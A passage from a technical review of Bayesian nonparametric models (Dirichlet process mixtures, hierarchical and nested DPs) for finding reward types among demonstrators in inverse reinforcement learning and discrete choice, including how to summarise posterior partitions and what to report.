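*A Bayesian Mixed Logit-Probit Model for Multinomial Choice* (Burda, Harding and Hausman, 2008) uses the Dirichlet process to estimate a density. The data cover 675 Houston households choosing among five grocery chains and an "other" category over 24 months. The first version of the model has one weight for the combined cost of price and distance, and the second adds a separate weight for distance.

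Most households cared little about either. The first version also found a peak for households very sensitive to shopping costs. The second found two smaller peaks, one for people who would travel farther for lower prices and one for people who would pay more to shop nearby. A normal random-coefficients model could not show these peaks. Burda and colleagues compared the models by their estimates and plots, without a measure of fit, so the evidence for the peaks is mostly visual.

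The average number of components was 9.2 with one weight and 18.1 with two, far more than the number of peaks. At Burda and colleagues' setting of $\alpha = 1$, the CRP's prior mean for 675 households is 7.1 components, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so 9.2 is within one standard deviation of the prior mean. When they varied $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 100, the overall shape of the density changed little, though higher values added small local features.

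The peaks depended on other modeling choices. In early runs, one component tended to spread over the whole range of tastes and smooth away the detail, so Burda and colleagues limited the width of each component. When they left out the households' general liking for each chain, the density broke into many more peaks, which suggests that a missing attribute can look like extra groups of people.

Krueger and colleagues provide the best test of prediction. They used a survey of 1,507 New Yorkers, each of whom made seven choices between a private ride, a shared ride and their current way of traveling. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted three models to 1,207 people and predicted one choice by each of the other 300. The table gives the average log predictive density (higher is better).

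| Distribution of tastes | People used for fitting | Held-out people | Time per fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal | −3,534.95 | −274.66 | 7 minutes |
| Two normals | −3,512.56 | −273.73 | 27 minutes |
| DP mixture of normals | −3,431.76 | −273.75 | 127 minutes |

The DP mixture fitted the training data best, even after a penalty for complexity. For new people, the three models predicted almost equally well, and each assigned a probability of about 40% to the choice a person made. In simulations where the true tastes were skewed or had several peaks, the DP mixture predicted best, but even the single normal was off by only about one percentage point on average. Predictions average over the whole population, which hides much of the error in the shape of the distribution.

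The shape of the distribution matters more when the question is how preferences vary across people. Under the single normal, the average cost of sharing a vehicle with strangers was about $7 per hour, with most people fairly near that figure. Under the DP mixture, about two thirds of people were indifferent to sharing or even liked it, and the remaining third would pay between $10 and $80 per hour to avoid it. A company deciding whether to offer private rides would draw different conclusions from the two models.

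Krueger and colleagues describe these people as two segments, but their own simulation shows that the method can split a single skewed population into two clusters. The percentiles they report for New York are consistent with either two separate groups or a long tail of increasingly reluctant sharers.

### Dynamic discrete choice and IRL

A detergent purchase has few consequences for later choices, but buying a car or changing jobs has many. Economists model such decisions by dynamic discrete choice, in which a person weighs the future as well as the present. In state $s$, the person picks the action with the highest value of

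$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] + \varepsilon(a).$$

Here $V(s')$ is the long-run value of the next state. The shock $\varepsilon(a)$ represents anything that affects the decision but is not in the data, such as a sudden need for a larger car. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), averaging over them gives the same values and choice probabilities as soft value iteration with $\eta = 1$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets out the equivalence. With $\gamma = 0$, the model reduces to the ordinary logit. With $\gamma > 0$, the likelihood again requires a planner, which adds the computation described for MCMC.

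In dynamic discrete choice, choices look random because people act optimally given shocks that the analyst cannot see, whereas in maximum entropy IRL they are random because people receive a bonus for varying their actions. The choice probabilities are the same, so the analyst cannot tell from behavior which account is right. Choi and Kim's likelihood differs slightly from both, because their demonstrators choose with some randomness now but plan as if they would always choose the best action later.

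Because of this equivalence, a DP mixture of rewards fitted with soft value iteration is also a DP mixture of dynamic discrete choice models. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler fits such a mixture, though they did not test it on economic data.

### What each field can take from the other

Economists pay close attention to which rewards behavior can distinguish. As van der Laan and colleagues explain, for any function $c(s)$ of the state, the reward

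$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid s,a]$$

leads to exactly the same behavior as $r$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c$ is 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere. Then $r'$ adds 1 to every action taken in the left lane and subtracts 0.9 from every action that leads there. A driver with this reward seems to enjoy being in the left lane and dislike entering it, yet drives just like a driver with the original reward. Two chains could therefore report what look like different types when the behavior is identical. A reward built from a few features often cannot express such a change, but one with a separate weight for every state and action can.

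Economists usually solve this by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by setting the reward for not buying to zero. An IRL analyst could do the same before comparing types. The choice of reference action matters when predicting behavior in a new environment. If roadworks made attempts to enter the left lane succeed only half the time, $r'$ would still subtract 0.9 from each attempt. The two drivers would then behave differently, because their behavior would match only if $r'$ subtracted 0.45.

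IRL could also borrow the normal components, so that each demonstrator has their own reward near the average for their group. This makes labels cheaper to update, because the probability of joining a group depends only on how close the demonstrator's current reward is to the group's average:

$$P(c_i = k \mid \text{rest}) \propto n_{-i,k}\, \mathcal{N}(r_i; m_k, S_k).$$

The sampler then calls the planner only when it updates a person's reward. With 100 demonstrators and one update each, it makes 100 planner calls per sweep, compared with 340 in the earlier example of Algorithm 8. But the chain may mix slowly when the groups are narrow, because each person's reward can then move only a little at a time. The model also needs enough data per person to tell individual variation from group differences. Its components are no longer exact reward types.

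A simpler improvement is to compare the mixture with a single normal distribution of rewards, as Krueger and colleagues did, and test both on people left out of the fit. Neither Choi and Kim nor Katupilla and Lakshminath tested whether a continuous range of preferences would explain the demonstrations equally well. If it does, predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer distinct types.

Economists can in turn use IRL methods for problems too large to solve exactly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Economists, however, usually want to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of cutting Denmark's very high tax on new cars, where past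 data were little help in predicting the effects. A study that estimated car owners' preferences found that cutting this tax and raising the tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off while reducing emissions. For a question like this, a good estimate of how preferences vary may be more useful than a count of types, because the effects depend on how many people would change their behavior and by how much.

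## Sharing reward types across sites and using known traits of demonstrators

Every model so far treats the demonstrators as random draws from a single population, but an analyst often knows more about them. The drivers may come from three cities, or a questionnaire may record who drives for a living. Lijoi, Prünster and Rebaudo (2022), in *Flexible clustering via hidden hierarchical Dirichlet priors*, discuss a study of pregnant women at 12 hospitals. Pooling all the women or fitting each hospital separately raises the same problems as pooling all demonstrators or fitting each one separately. With reward types, separate fits also cannot show when two sites share a type.

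### Why separate Dirichlet processes share no types

Suppose each city $j$ has its own distribution of rewards, $G_j \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0)$. Each $G_j$ is a list of reward functions drawn independently from $G_0$. Independent draws from a continuous $G_0$ never coincide, so no two cities share a reward. If left-lane drivers live in all three cities, the model treats them as three types and has to learn their reward separately for each city.

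Learning $G_0$ from the data does not help. As Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005) explain in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, the cities could share an unknown mean for $G_0$, which would tell the model roughly where rewards lie, but their lists would still have no reward in common. Their solution is the hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP), in which the cities' common base distribution is itself a draw from a DP:

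$$G \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0), \qquad G_j \mid G \sim \mathrm{DP}(\kappa, G).$$

$G$ is a list of types with overall shares $\rho_k$, and every city draws its types from that list. City $j$ has its own shares $\pi_{jk}$, which follow a modified stick-breaking rule:

$$v_{jk} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\Big(\kappa\rho_k,\; \kappa\Big(1 - \sum_{l \le k}\rho_l\Big)\Big), \qquad \pi_{jk} = v_{jk}\prod_{l<k}(1 - v_{jl}).$$

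This is the earlier model in which each person has a mix of types, but with cities in place of people and no fixed $K$. The role of $\kappa$ is the same. The levels can also be nested, with trajectories within people and people within cities.

### A worked example with three cities

Teh and colleagues describe the groupings that the HDP implies as a Chinese restaurant franchise. Each city is a restaurant, and all the restaurants share one menu of reward types. A new driver is placed in two steps:

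1. The driver joins an existing local group in their city with probability proportional to its size, or opens a new local group with probability proportional to $\kappa$.
2. A new local group takes an existing type with probability proportional to the number of local groups, in all cities, that already have it. It takes a brand-new type with probability proportional to $\alpha$.

Suppose there are three cities with five drivers each. In each of the first two cities, all five drivers form one local group with the left-lane type. In the third, three drivers form a left-lane group and two form a right-lane group. There are then four local groups, three of them left-lane. With $\alpha = \kappa = 1$, a sixth driver in the first city joins the existing group with probability 5/6. If she starts a new group, its type is left-lane with probability 3/5, right-lane with probability 1/5 and a new type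 with probability 1/5. She is therefore a left-lane driver with probability $5/6 + 1/6 \times 3/5 \approx 93\%$.

The table compares this with separate DPs and with one CRP for all 15 drivers, also with $\alpha = 1$. Each cell gives the probabilities of the left-lane type, the right-lane type and a new type.

| Next driver's city | HDP | Separate DPs | One pooled CRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93%, 3%, 3% | 83%, 0%, 17% | 81%, 13%, 6% |
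| Third | 60%, 37%, 3% | 50%, 33%, 17% | 81%, 13%, 6% |
| A fourth city, with no drivers yet | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 81%, 13%, 6% |

Only the HDP treats the right-lane type as common in the third city and rare but possible in the first. Its prediction for the fourth city depends on the number of local groups with each type, not the number of drivers, so a city that supplied most of the recordings would not dominate the prediction.

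Two local groups in one city can have the same type, so the analyst should count types and not local groups. The prior on that count also changes. For five drivers in each of three cities, with every concentration parameter at 1, the prior mean is 6.9 types with separate DPs, 3.3 with a pooled CRP and 2.5 with the HDP. An analyst who moves from one model to another should therefore choose the parameters again. Under the HDP, two drivers from different cities share a type with prior probability $1/(1+\alpha)$. For two drivers from the same city, the probability is

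$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa} + \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha},$$

which is 75% when both parameters are 1.

The sampler needs only a small change. When it updates driver $i$ in city $j$, it gives type $k$ a weight of

$$(n_{jk} + \kappa\rho_k)\, P(X_{ji} \mid r_k, \eta),$$

where $n_{jk}$ is the number of other drivers in the city with that type. Candidate new types share a prior weight of $\kappa$ times the share of $G$ that no current type has. The sampler also has to update $\rho$. Teh and colleagues derive these steps for conjugate models and recommend adapting Neal's methods to the rest, which would include rewards.

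### Grouping whole sites with a nested Dirichlet process

Under the HDP, two cities have exactly the same mix of types with probability zero. To find out which cities are alike, an analyst needs a model that also groups cities. The nested DP applies the CRP to the cities, with its own concentration parameter $\alpha_s$, and gives each group of cities a separate draw from $\mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0)$. Cities in the same group have identical distributions of rewards. (The WAND model for rankings also places one DP inside another, but there the inner one groups options.)

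Because the draws are separate, different groups of cities again have no types in common. If two cities share even one type, the model must put them in the same group and give them the same share of every other type. Camerlenghi, Dunson and colleagues (2018) proved in *Latent nested nonparametric priors* that this problem affects nested processes in general. They simulated two samples of 100 numbers. Half of each sample came from a normal distribution centered at 5, and the other half came from one centered at 10 in the first sample and at 0 in the second. The fitted model either described each sample well but missed the shared component, or found the shared component but gave both samples all three peaks. With reward types, the first error would count a shared type twice, and the second would assign right-lane drivers to a city that has none.

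Denti, Camerlenghi and colleagues (2020), in *A Common Atom Model for the Bayesian Nonparametric Analysis of Nested Data*, fix this by giving all the groups one list of types and letting only the shares differ between groups. Two cities still fall in the same group with prior probability $1/(1+\alpha_s)$, but drivers in different groups can now share a type. Two drivers from different cities do so with probability

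$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha_s}\Big[\frac{1}{1+\alpha} + \frac{\alpha_s}{1+2\alpha}\Big].$$

With both parameters at 1, this is 5/12, of which 1/4 comes from cities in the same group. Learning that two such drivers share a type therefore raises the probability that their cities belong together from 50% to 60%. Under the nested DP it would rise to 100%. (One statement of the model in the paper swaps the two concentration parameters, so anyone coding it should follow the original definition.)

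Denti and colleagues compared the two models on simulated measurements:

- **Twelve sites from six distributions.** With 25 observations per site, the common atoms model found four groups of sites. With 50 or 75, it found all six and placed every site correctly. The nested DP found five.
- **Twenty-four sites from four overlapping distributions.** Both models grouped the sites perfectly. But the ARI for the individual observations was 0.77 for the common atoms model and 0.09 for the nested DP, which found two of the five components.
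- **Ten sites from three distributions, with many zeros and ones.** The nested DP put all ten in one group. The common atoms model found the correct three groups with the most data, but with smaller samples its count varied between two and seven.

This is good evidence for sharing the list of types, but the last result is a reason to be cautious about counting groups of sites. These results also came from direct measurements, and a driver's reward is much harder to observe.

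One limitation of the common atoms model is that it assumes sites are fairly similar. The types come in the same order for every group, and the early ones tend to have large shares everywhere, so the prior correlation between two sites' distributions is always above 1/2. Lijoi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the groups' distributions from an HDP, which allows any correlation between 0 and 1. Either model needs a good number of sites. With three cities, for example, there are only five possible groupings, and an analyst could simply compare the cities' estimated shares.

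The model can also treat each person as a site, and it then groups people who have the same mix of goals across their trajectories. Denti and colleagues used the same structure to analyze counts of 119 kinds of gut bacteria in each of 38 people, and the model found three groups. One contained almost all the African Americans, one consisted mostly of rural Africans, and one was a single person. The model had no information about nationality, so the match between the groups and nationality is evidence that the groups are real.

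### Letting a trait shift the type probabilities

An analyst can also put a known trait into the prior. One way is to let each stick-breaking fraction depend on a person's traits $x$:

$$v_k(x) = \Phi(a_k + b_k \cdot x), \qquad \pi_k(x) = v_k(x)\prod_{l<k}\big(1 - v_l(x)\big).$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The rewards $r_k$ do not depend on $x$, so each type has the same reward for every demonstrator and only its frequency varies. As *The Dependent Dirichlet Process and Related Models* (2020) explains, if there are no traits and each $a_k$ is a standard normal draw, the model is exactly a DP with concentration 1. *Bayesian nonparametric multiway regression for clustered binomial data* (2019) also uses standard normal priors for the coefficients $b_k$.

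Let $x = 1$ for professional drivers and 0 for others. Suppose the first type is left-lane, with $a_1 = 0$ and $b_1 = 1$, and the second is right-lane, with $a_2 = b_2 = 0$. Then 50% of non-professional drivers are left-lane and 25% are right-lane, compared with 84% and 8% of professionals.

Knowing a demonstrator's trait still leaves their type uncertain. In the weaker version of the lane example, drivers choose their favored lane 60% of the time. If a driver keeps right in 8 of 10 choices, those choices favor the right-lane type by odds of $1.5^6 \approx 11$ to 1. If we consider only these two types, her probability of being right-lane is 85% if she is not a professional and 52% if she is. After 20 choices with 16 to the right, these probabilities rise to 98% and 92%.

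A trait, such as a city's speed limit, can also belong to a whole site. *Nested Atoms Model with Application to Clustering Big Population-Scale Single-Cell Data* (2026) extends the common atoms idea to this case by modeling each site's traits along with its observations and using both to group the sites.

### Shared priors and road conditions in reward learning

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, share information between tasks without any types. Each task, or each demonstrator, has its own reward and its own rationality parameter. All of these come from population distributions that the model learns at the same time. The rewards are positive and add up to one over the states, with a Dirichlet prior. Despite the name, this prior only spreads reward over states and does not group demonstrators. (*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*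 uses "multi-task" differently, for a mixture in which trajectories do share rewards.)

In one experiment, each randomly generated task had a single demonstration of 50 steps. With 20 tasks, the shared prior produced clearly better policies than a model with one reward for everyone. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, because it learned more about the population while the single-reward model slowly got worse. In another experiment, with ten demonstrations in total, the shared prior's gain over imitating the demonstrator also grew with the number of tasks.

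Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the Boltzmann form hard to justify, so they also proposed a second model. It estimates each demonstrator's policy, then infers rewards under which that policy is nearly optimal, with a prior on how far from optimal it may be. On a five-state problem, the second model consistently beat imitation, while the simplest sampler for the first model converged slowly.

These results show that sharing information helps even when everyone has a different reward, so an HDP's improvement over separate fits is not by itself evidence of reward types. Like a single mixture, the HDP also needs to be compared with a model that uses a continuous distribution of rewards.

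Rajasekaran and colleagues cite Shimosaka and colleagues (2015), who extended nonparametric IRL with several rewards to driving on roads that differed in width, number of lanes and whether traffic ran one way or both. A driver who only wants to avoid scraping her car will slow down on a narrow street, even though her reward hasn't changed. If the MDP leaves out road width, the model may split the same drivers into a fast type and a slow type depending on the road.

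Each site should therefore have its own transition probabilities, which means planning takes more computation. In the earlier Algorithm 8 example, a sweep took 300 planner calls for possible new types and 40 for reward updates. With three cities, each updated reward has to be solved in all three, so the 40 calls become 120. A candidate type has to be solved in the city of the driver being updated, and in the other two only if the sampler accepts it. The total rises from 340 to about 420. But with data from several cities, the sampler can distinguish rewards that lead to the same behavior in one of them, such as the two left-lane rewards that led to different behavior only once there were roadworks.

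### When the added structure helps and when it harms

The HDP is most useful when many sites have few demonstrators each and the same types occur at several of them. The model can then reuse rewards learned at other sites, so a small site's data are needed only to infer which type each demonstrator has. If every site has plenty of data, separate fits will recover nearly the same rewards as the HDP, though the analyst must match the types across sites by hand. If the sites all have the same mix of types, a pooled CRP is enough. With only a few sites, the data constrain $\kappa$ only weakly, so the analyst should check how the inferred number of types changes over a range of $\kappa$ values.

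Using traits is riskier. Suppose the analyst fixes the shares in the example above, but professionals actually have the same shares as other drivers. If a professional keeps right in all five choices, this multiplies the odds of the right-lane type by only $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$. That is too little to overcome the prior odds of 10.6 to 1 against it, so the model would label every right-lane professional as left-lane. With the correct shares, it would label 34% of them correctly. Learning the coefficients reduces this risk, but only if the study has enough people with the trait.

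Irrelevant traits also affect the prior. With no traits, any two people share a type with prior probability 50%. With eight yes-or-no traits coded as 0 and 1 and standard normal coefficients, the probability stays at 50% for two people with none of the traits but rises to 75% for two people with all eight. Coding each trait as −1 and 1 removes this asymmetry, and narrower priors on the coefficients keep the probability near 50%. *Bayesian dependent mixture models* (2023) warns that it is hard to see how such settings affect the shares, which is another reason to simulate demonstrators from the prior.

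It is best to fit the model without traits first and check whether the types correspond to them, as the bacterial groups did to nationality. Once a trait is in the prior, the prior itself produces part of any match between type and trait. The analyst can then add the trait and test whether it improves predictions for people held out of the fit, and can fit the model a third time with the trait values shuffled among people. If the real values predict no better than the shuffled ones, the analyst should leave the trait out.

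## Summarizing the posterior over groupings

A long MCMC run produces thousands of groupings, and nearly all of them may be different. In *Bayesian cluster analysis*, Wade and Ghahramani (2015) grouped 82 galaxies by velocity, and their 10,000 posterior samples contained 9,636 different partitions. Katupilla and Lakshminath scored the grouping at the end of a single run. That grouping is at best one draw from the posterior, and another draw could look quite different.

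### Label switching

A sampler numbers its clusters only for bookkeeping, so swapping the numbers of two clusters, while each keeps its members and reward, does not change the posterior probability. With $m$ clusters there are $m!$ equivalent numberings. The resulting problem is label switching, which *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) calls a central challenge in computing with mixture models.

Suppose the two-lane data contain a left-lane type with a reward difference of 2 and a right-lane type with a difference of −2. If the left-lane type is number 1 in half of the posterior samples and number 2 in the rest, the average reward difference is zero for both type 1 and type 2. These averages describe a driver who doesn't care about lanes, although no sample contains one. The number of clusters also varies between samples, so "type 3" may exist in only some of them.

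One remedy is to renumber the clusters in each sample so that they match across samples. Papastamoulis (2015) provides eight algorithms for this in *label.switching*. But *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) warns that matching is particularly difficult when a model has surplus components, because they may be empty or overlap with others. A simpler approach is to use only quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as the number of types or whether two particular people share a type. *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) points out that such quantities require no renumbering.

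### The co-clustering matrix and two losses

The co-clustering matrix records, for every pair of demonstrators, the proportion of the $S$ posterior samples in which they share a type:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\big(c_i^{(s)} = c_j^{(s)}\big).$$

To summarize these probabilities with a single partition $\hat c$, the analyst chooses a loss, which measures how bad $\hat c$ would be if the true partition were $c$. The analyst then looks for the $\hat c$ with the smallest average loss over the posterior. The simplest loss is 0 for the right partition and 1 for any other, and the most probable partition minimizes its average. This loss penalizes a partition that misplaces one person as much as one that misplaces everyone. Dahl (2006), in *Model-Based Clustering for Expression Data via a Dirichlet Process Mixture Model*, adds that the most probable partition may be only slightly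 more probable than a very different one.

Binder's loss counts the pairs of people on which two partitions disagree. If wrongly separating a pair is as costly as wrongly joining one, the expected loss depends only on the co-clustering matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(c,\hat c)] = \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathbf{1}(\hat c_i = \hat c_j) - p_{ij}\big|.$$

The variation of information (VI) compares partitions by the information they carry about who belongs where:

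$$\mathrm{VI}(c,\hat c) = H(c) + H(\hat c) - 2I(c,\hat c), \qquad H(c) = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\log_2\frac{n_a}{n}, \qquad I(c,\hat c) = \sum_{a,b}\frac{n_{ab}}{n}\log_2\frac{n\,n_{ab}}{n_a n_b}.$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the sizes of group $a$ in $c$ and group $b$ in $\hat c$, and $n_{ab}$ is the number of people in both. The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the group of a randomly chosen person. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the person's group in the other partition reduces that uncertainty. VI is zero for identical partitions and at most $\log_2 n$.

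### An example with four demonstrators

Suppose a posterior for four demonstrators contains just three partitions.

| Partition | Posterior probability | Types | Expected Binder loss | Expected VI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.40 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.54 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 0.35 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.25 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The co-clustering matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
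|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

The partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} has an expected Binder loss of $0.60 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.3$, because joining 3 and 4 is wrong with probability 0.60, and separating 3 from 1 and from 2 is wrong with probability 0.35 each. The VI distance between this partition and the three-group partition {1, 2}, {3}, {4} is $1 + 1.5 - 2 = 0.5$ bits, since their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits and their mutual information is 1 bit. The distance between {1, 2, 3}, {4} and the three-group partition is 0.69 bits, so the three-group partition has an expected VI of $0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.69 \approx 0.44$ bits.

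The three-group partition has the lowest expected loss of all 15 possible partitions under both losses, even though it is the least probable of the three partitions in the posterior and the probability of exactly two types is 75%. Only demonstrator 3's group is uncertain, and in such cases minimizing either loss puts the uncertain demonstrator in a separate group unless one existing group has more than half of the probability. A group with one member in the estimated partition can therefore reflect uncertainty about that demonstrator instead of evidence for another type. The analyst should take the number of types from its own posterior distribution, not from the number of groups in the estimate.

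The estimate also depends on the penalties. If wrongly separating two people carries twice the penalty of wrongly joining them, the expected Binder losses become 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, in the order of the table, and the estimate changes to {1, 2}, {3, 4}. *Loss-based Objective and Penalizing Priors for Model Selection Problems* (2023) notes that unequal penalties can reduce the Binder loss's tendency to produce too many clusters.

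That tendency was strong in Wade and Ghahramani's simulations with four overlapping normal components. Binder's loss gave nine clusters with 200 points and 41 with 1,600, while VI gave four in both cases. The extra clusters consisted of points on the borders between components. VI is therefore the better default when readers are likely to interpret the groups as types, but it can also give too few groups, as a later example shows.

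### Searching for the best partition

Twenty demonstrators have about 52 trillion possible partitions, so a program cannot check them all. Dahl's least-squares method checks only the partitions in the posterior samples. It represents each one as a matrix, with a 1 for each pair of demonstrators that shares a group and a 0 for each pair that doesn't, and picks the partition whose matrix has the smallest sum of squared differences from the co-clustering matrix. Because the entries are all zeros and ones, this ranks partitions in the same order as Binder's loss with equal penalties.

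But the best partition may not be among the samples. Wade and Ghahramani use a greedy search that considers nearby partitions, made by merging or splitting groups, and moves to the one with the lowest expected loss, stopping when no move lowers the loss further. In almost all their examples, the result had a lower expected loss than any sampled partition.

Many analysts now use SALSO, which Dahl, Johnson and Müller published in 2022. *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026), for example, combines it with VI and a co-clustering matrix. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) describes its main steps:

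1. Take each person out of their group and put them in the existing or new group that gives the lowest expected loss.
2. Break up a whole group and reassign its members one at a time. Undo the change if the expected loss has not fallen.
3. Repeat from several random starts and keep the best result.

The software makes 16 runs by default. It also limits how many clusters the search may consider, and R Documentation's *salso* warns that this limit has an important effect on how interpretable the result is. An analyst who changes the limit should report the change.

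### Credible balls

A credible interval shows the uncertainty around an estimated number. Wade and Ghahramani's equivalent for a partition is a credible ball, the set of all partitions within a distance $\epsilon^*$ of the estimate. The radius $\epsilon^*$ is the smallest that captures, say, 95% of the posterior. The analyst finds it by computing the distance from the estimate to every posterior sample and taking the smallest radius that covers 95% of them.

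In the four-person example, the 95% ball under VI has a radius of 0.69 and includes all three partitions. A 60% ball has a radius of 0.5 and leaves out {1, 2, 3}, {4}. With real data, a ball contains far too many partitions to list, so Wade and Ghahramani report the most distant members among those with the fewest clusters, the most distant among those with the most clusters, and the most distant overall. For the galaxies, the VI estimate had three clusters, but the 95% ball included partitions with as few as two and as many as 15. They found that a heat map of the co-clustering matrix understated this uncertainty.

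It is unclear how often such a ball contains the true partition. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Bayesian Cluster Analysis*, asks whether a 95% ball would contain it in 95% of repeated studies. An analyst can test this for reward types by simulating demonstrators with known types.

Page, Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering*, object that the groupings in a ball may have little in common except their distance from the estimate. They instead look for the largest set of people whose grouping has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the example, this core consists of demonstrators 1, 2 and 4, because every sample groups them as {1, 2}, {4}. Demonstrator 3 joins 4 with probability 0.40, joins 1 and 2 with probability 0.35, and has a separate type with probability 0.25. This description is much easier to understand than a radius of 0.69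 bits. Page and colleagues also use the number of groups in the core, here two, as a lower-bound estimate of the number of clusters.

### When the posterior has several modes

Sometimes the posterior favors two or more quite different explanations, and any single partition hides this. In *Beyond point estimation*, Balocchi and Wade (2025) simulated data from two overlapping normal distributions with means of −1.1 and 1.1. The posterior median number of clusters was seven. The most probable partition and the VI estimate each had one cluster, the estimate based on the adjusted Rand index had four, and the estimate based on Binder's loss had 59.

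The WASABI method summarizes the posterior by a few weighted partitions. It works like k-means clustering applied to the posterior samples. The program assigns each sample to the nearest representative partition, replaces each representative with the partition that has the lowest expected VI for the samples assigned to it, and repeats. The weight of a representative is its share of the samples. In the simulation, two representatives were enough. One had a single cluster and a weight of about 50%, and the other had roughly the two true groups.

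For the four demonstrators, the best pair of representative groupings is {1, 2}, {3, 4} with a weight of 0.65 and {1, 2, 3}, {4} with a weight of 0.35. The average distance from a sample to its representative falls from 0.44 bits with the single estimate to 0.13 bits with two. Both representatives have two types, which is the most probable number. The earlier three-group estimate puts two demonstrators together exactly when both representatives do.

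Balocchi and Wade recommend plotting the average distance against the number of representatives and stopping when adding another brings little improvement. The search can get stuck, so it should be run from several starting points. *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (Li and Wade, 2026) extends the method to models that leave some observations unclustered. Such models would suit demonstrators whose recordings are mostly noise, but an ordinary DP mixture assigns every demonstrator a type.

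### Estimating rewards for the chosen groups

Once the partition is fixed, the simplest way to estimate the rewards is to run ordinary Bayesian IRL on each group's trajectories. Labels can no longer switch, and the sampler needs no planner calls for possible new types. But the results don't account for uncertainty about who belongs to each group. Page and colleagues stress that the chosen partition often has a posterior probability close to zero.

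*Bayesian local clustering of functional data via semi-Markovian random partitions* (2025) reuses the original samples instead. Applied to rewards, its formula for a chosen group $C$ is

$$\hat r_C = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} r^{(s)}_{c_i^{(s)}}.$$

In each sample, this method averages the rewards of the clusters that contain the group's members. It works well for stable groups but can mislead for uncertain ones. Suppose demonstrators 1 and 2 have a left-lane reward difference of 2, demonstrator 4 has −2, and demonstrator 3 has 0 when alone. The estimate for demonstrator 3 is $0.40 \times (-2) + 0.35 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 = -0.1$. This looks like indifference between lanes, although 75% of the posterior gives demonstrator 3 a strong preference one way or the other.

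Page and colleagues' core is a compromise. The analyst keeps the samples in which the core's grouping holds and, for each core group, records the reward of the cluster that contains it. The cluster's other members can vary between samples, so the spread of the rewards reflects some of the uncertainty about membership. Demonstrator 3 gets no separate reward estimate, only the three probabilities above.

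### Making rewards comparable before averaging

Different reward weights can produce the same behavior, so raw averages and intervals for the weights can be hard to interpret. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states exactly which changes to the reward leave behavior the same under the Boltzmann model, given the transition probabilities, the discount factor and $\eta$. One is potential shaping, the change based on $c(s)$ that made a driver seem to enjoy the left lane but dislike entering it. The other moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. This second change cannot happen when the reward is $R(s,a)$, which does not depend on the next state.

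The highway simulator has a simple case of shaping. The car is always in exactly one of three lanes, so adding the same number to all three lane weights does not change the driving. Lane weights of (4, 2, 0) and (9, 7, 5) describe the same preferences, but an interval based on the raw weights would make each lane's weight look very uncertain. Subtracting the mean of the three weights turns both into (2, 0, −2).

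The scale also needs attention, because it depends on the chosen $\eta$ (a later section covers cases where it creates false types). Zhu and colleagues restrict rewards to a centered and normalized form. For a mixture of reward types, the steps are:

1. In each posterior sample, remove shaping by centering weights like those for the lanes. With a separate weight for every state and action, fix a reference action's reward at zero, as economists do.
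2. Divide the remaining weights by their length. The order matters, because dividing first would make (4, 2, 0) and (9, 7, 5) look like different preferences.
3. Average the results over the samples. The length of the average shows how well the samples agree on direction. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and close to 0 if they point in all directions.

If the weights are hard to center, the analyst can compare advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than following the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that potential shaping leaves advantages unchanged.

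Normalizing removes information about how strong preferences are, so the report should also give predicted behavior, such as the probability of choosing the left lane on an empty road. An agent that must act for a group should use the unnormalized posterior mean, since Ramachandran and Amir's result about the smallest expected loss applies to that mean.

### What to report

A report on reward types should contain:

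- whether the labels belong to people or trajectories, how many there were, and the values or priors used for $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $G_0$;
- the full posterior distribution of the type count beside its prior distribution, with a note on how the count behaves in large samples;
- the estimated partition, the loss and penalties, the search settings, and whether separate chains give the same estimate;
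- the co-clustering matrix, with people in the same estimated group next to each other;
- the core of people whose grouping is nearly certain, and the probabilities of the possible places for anyone outside it;
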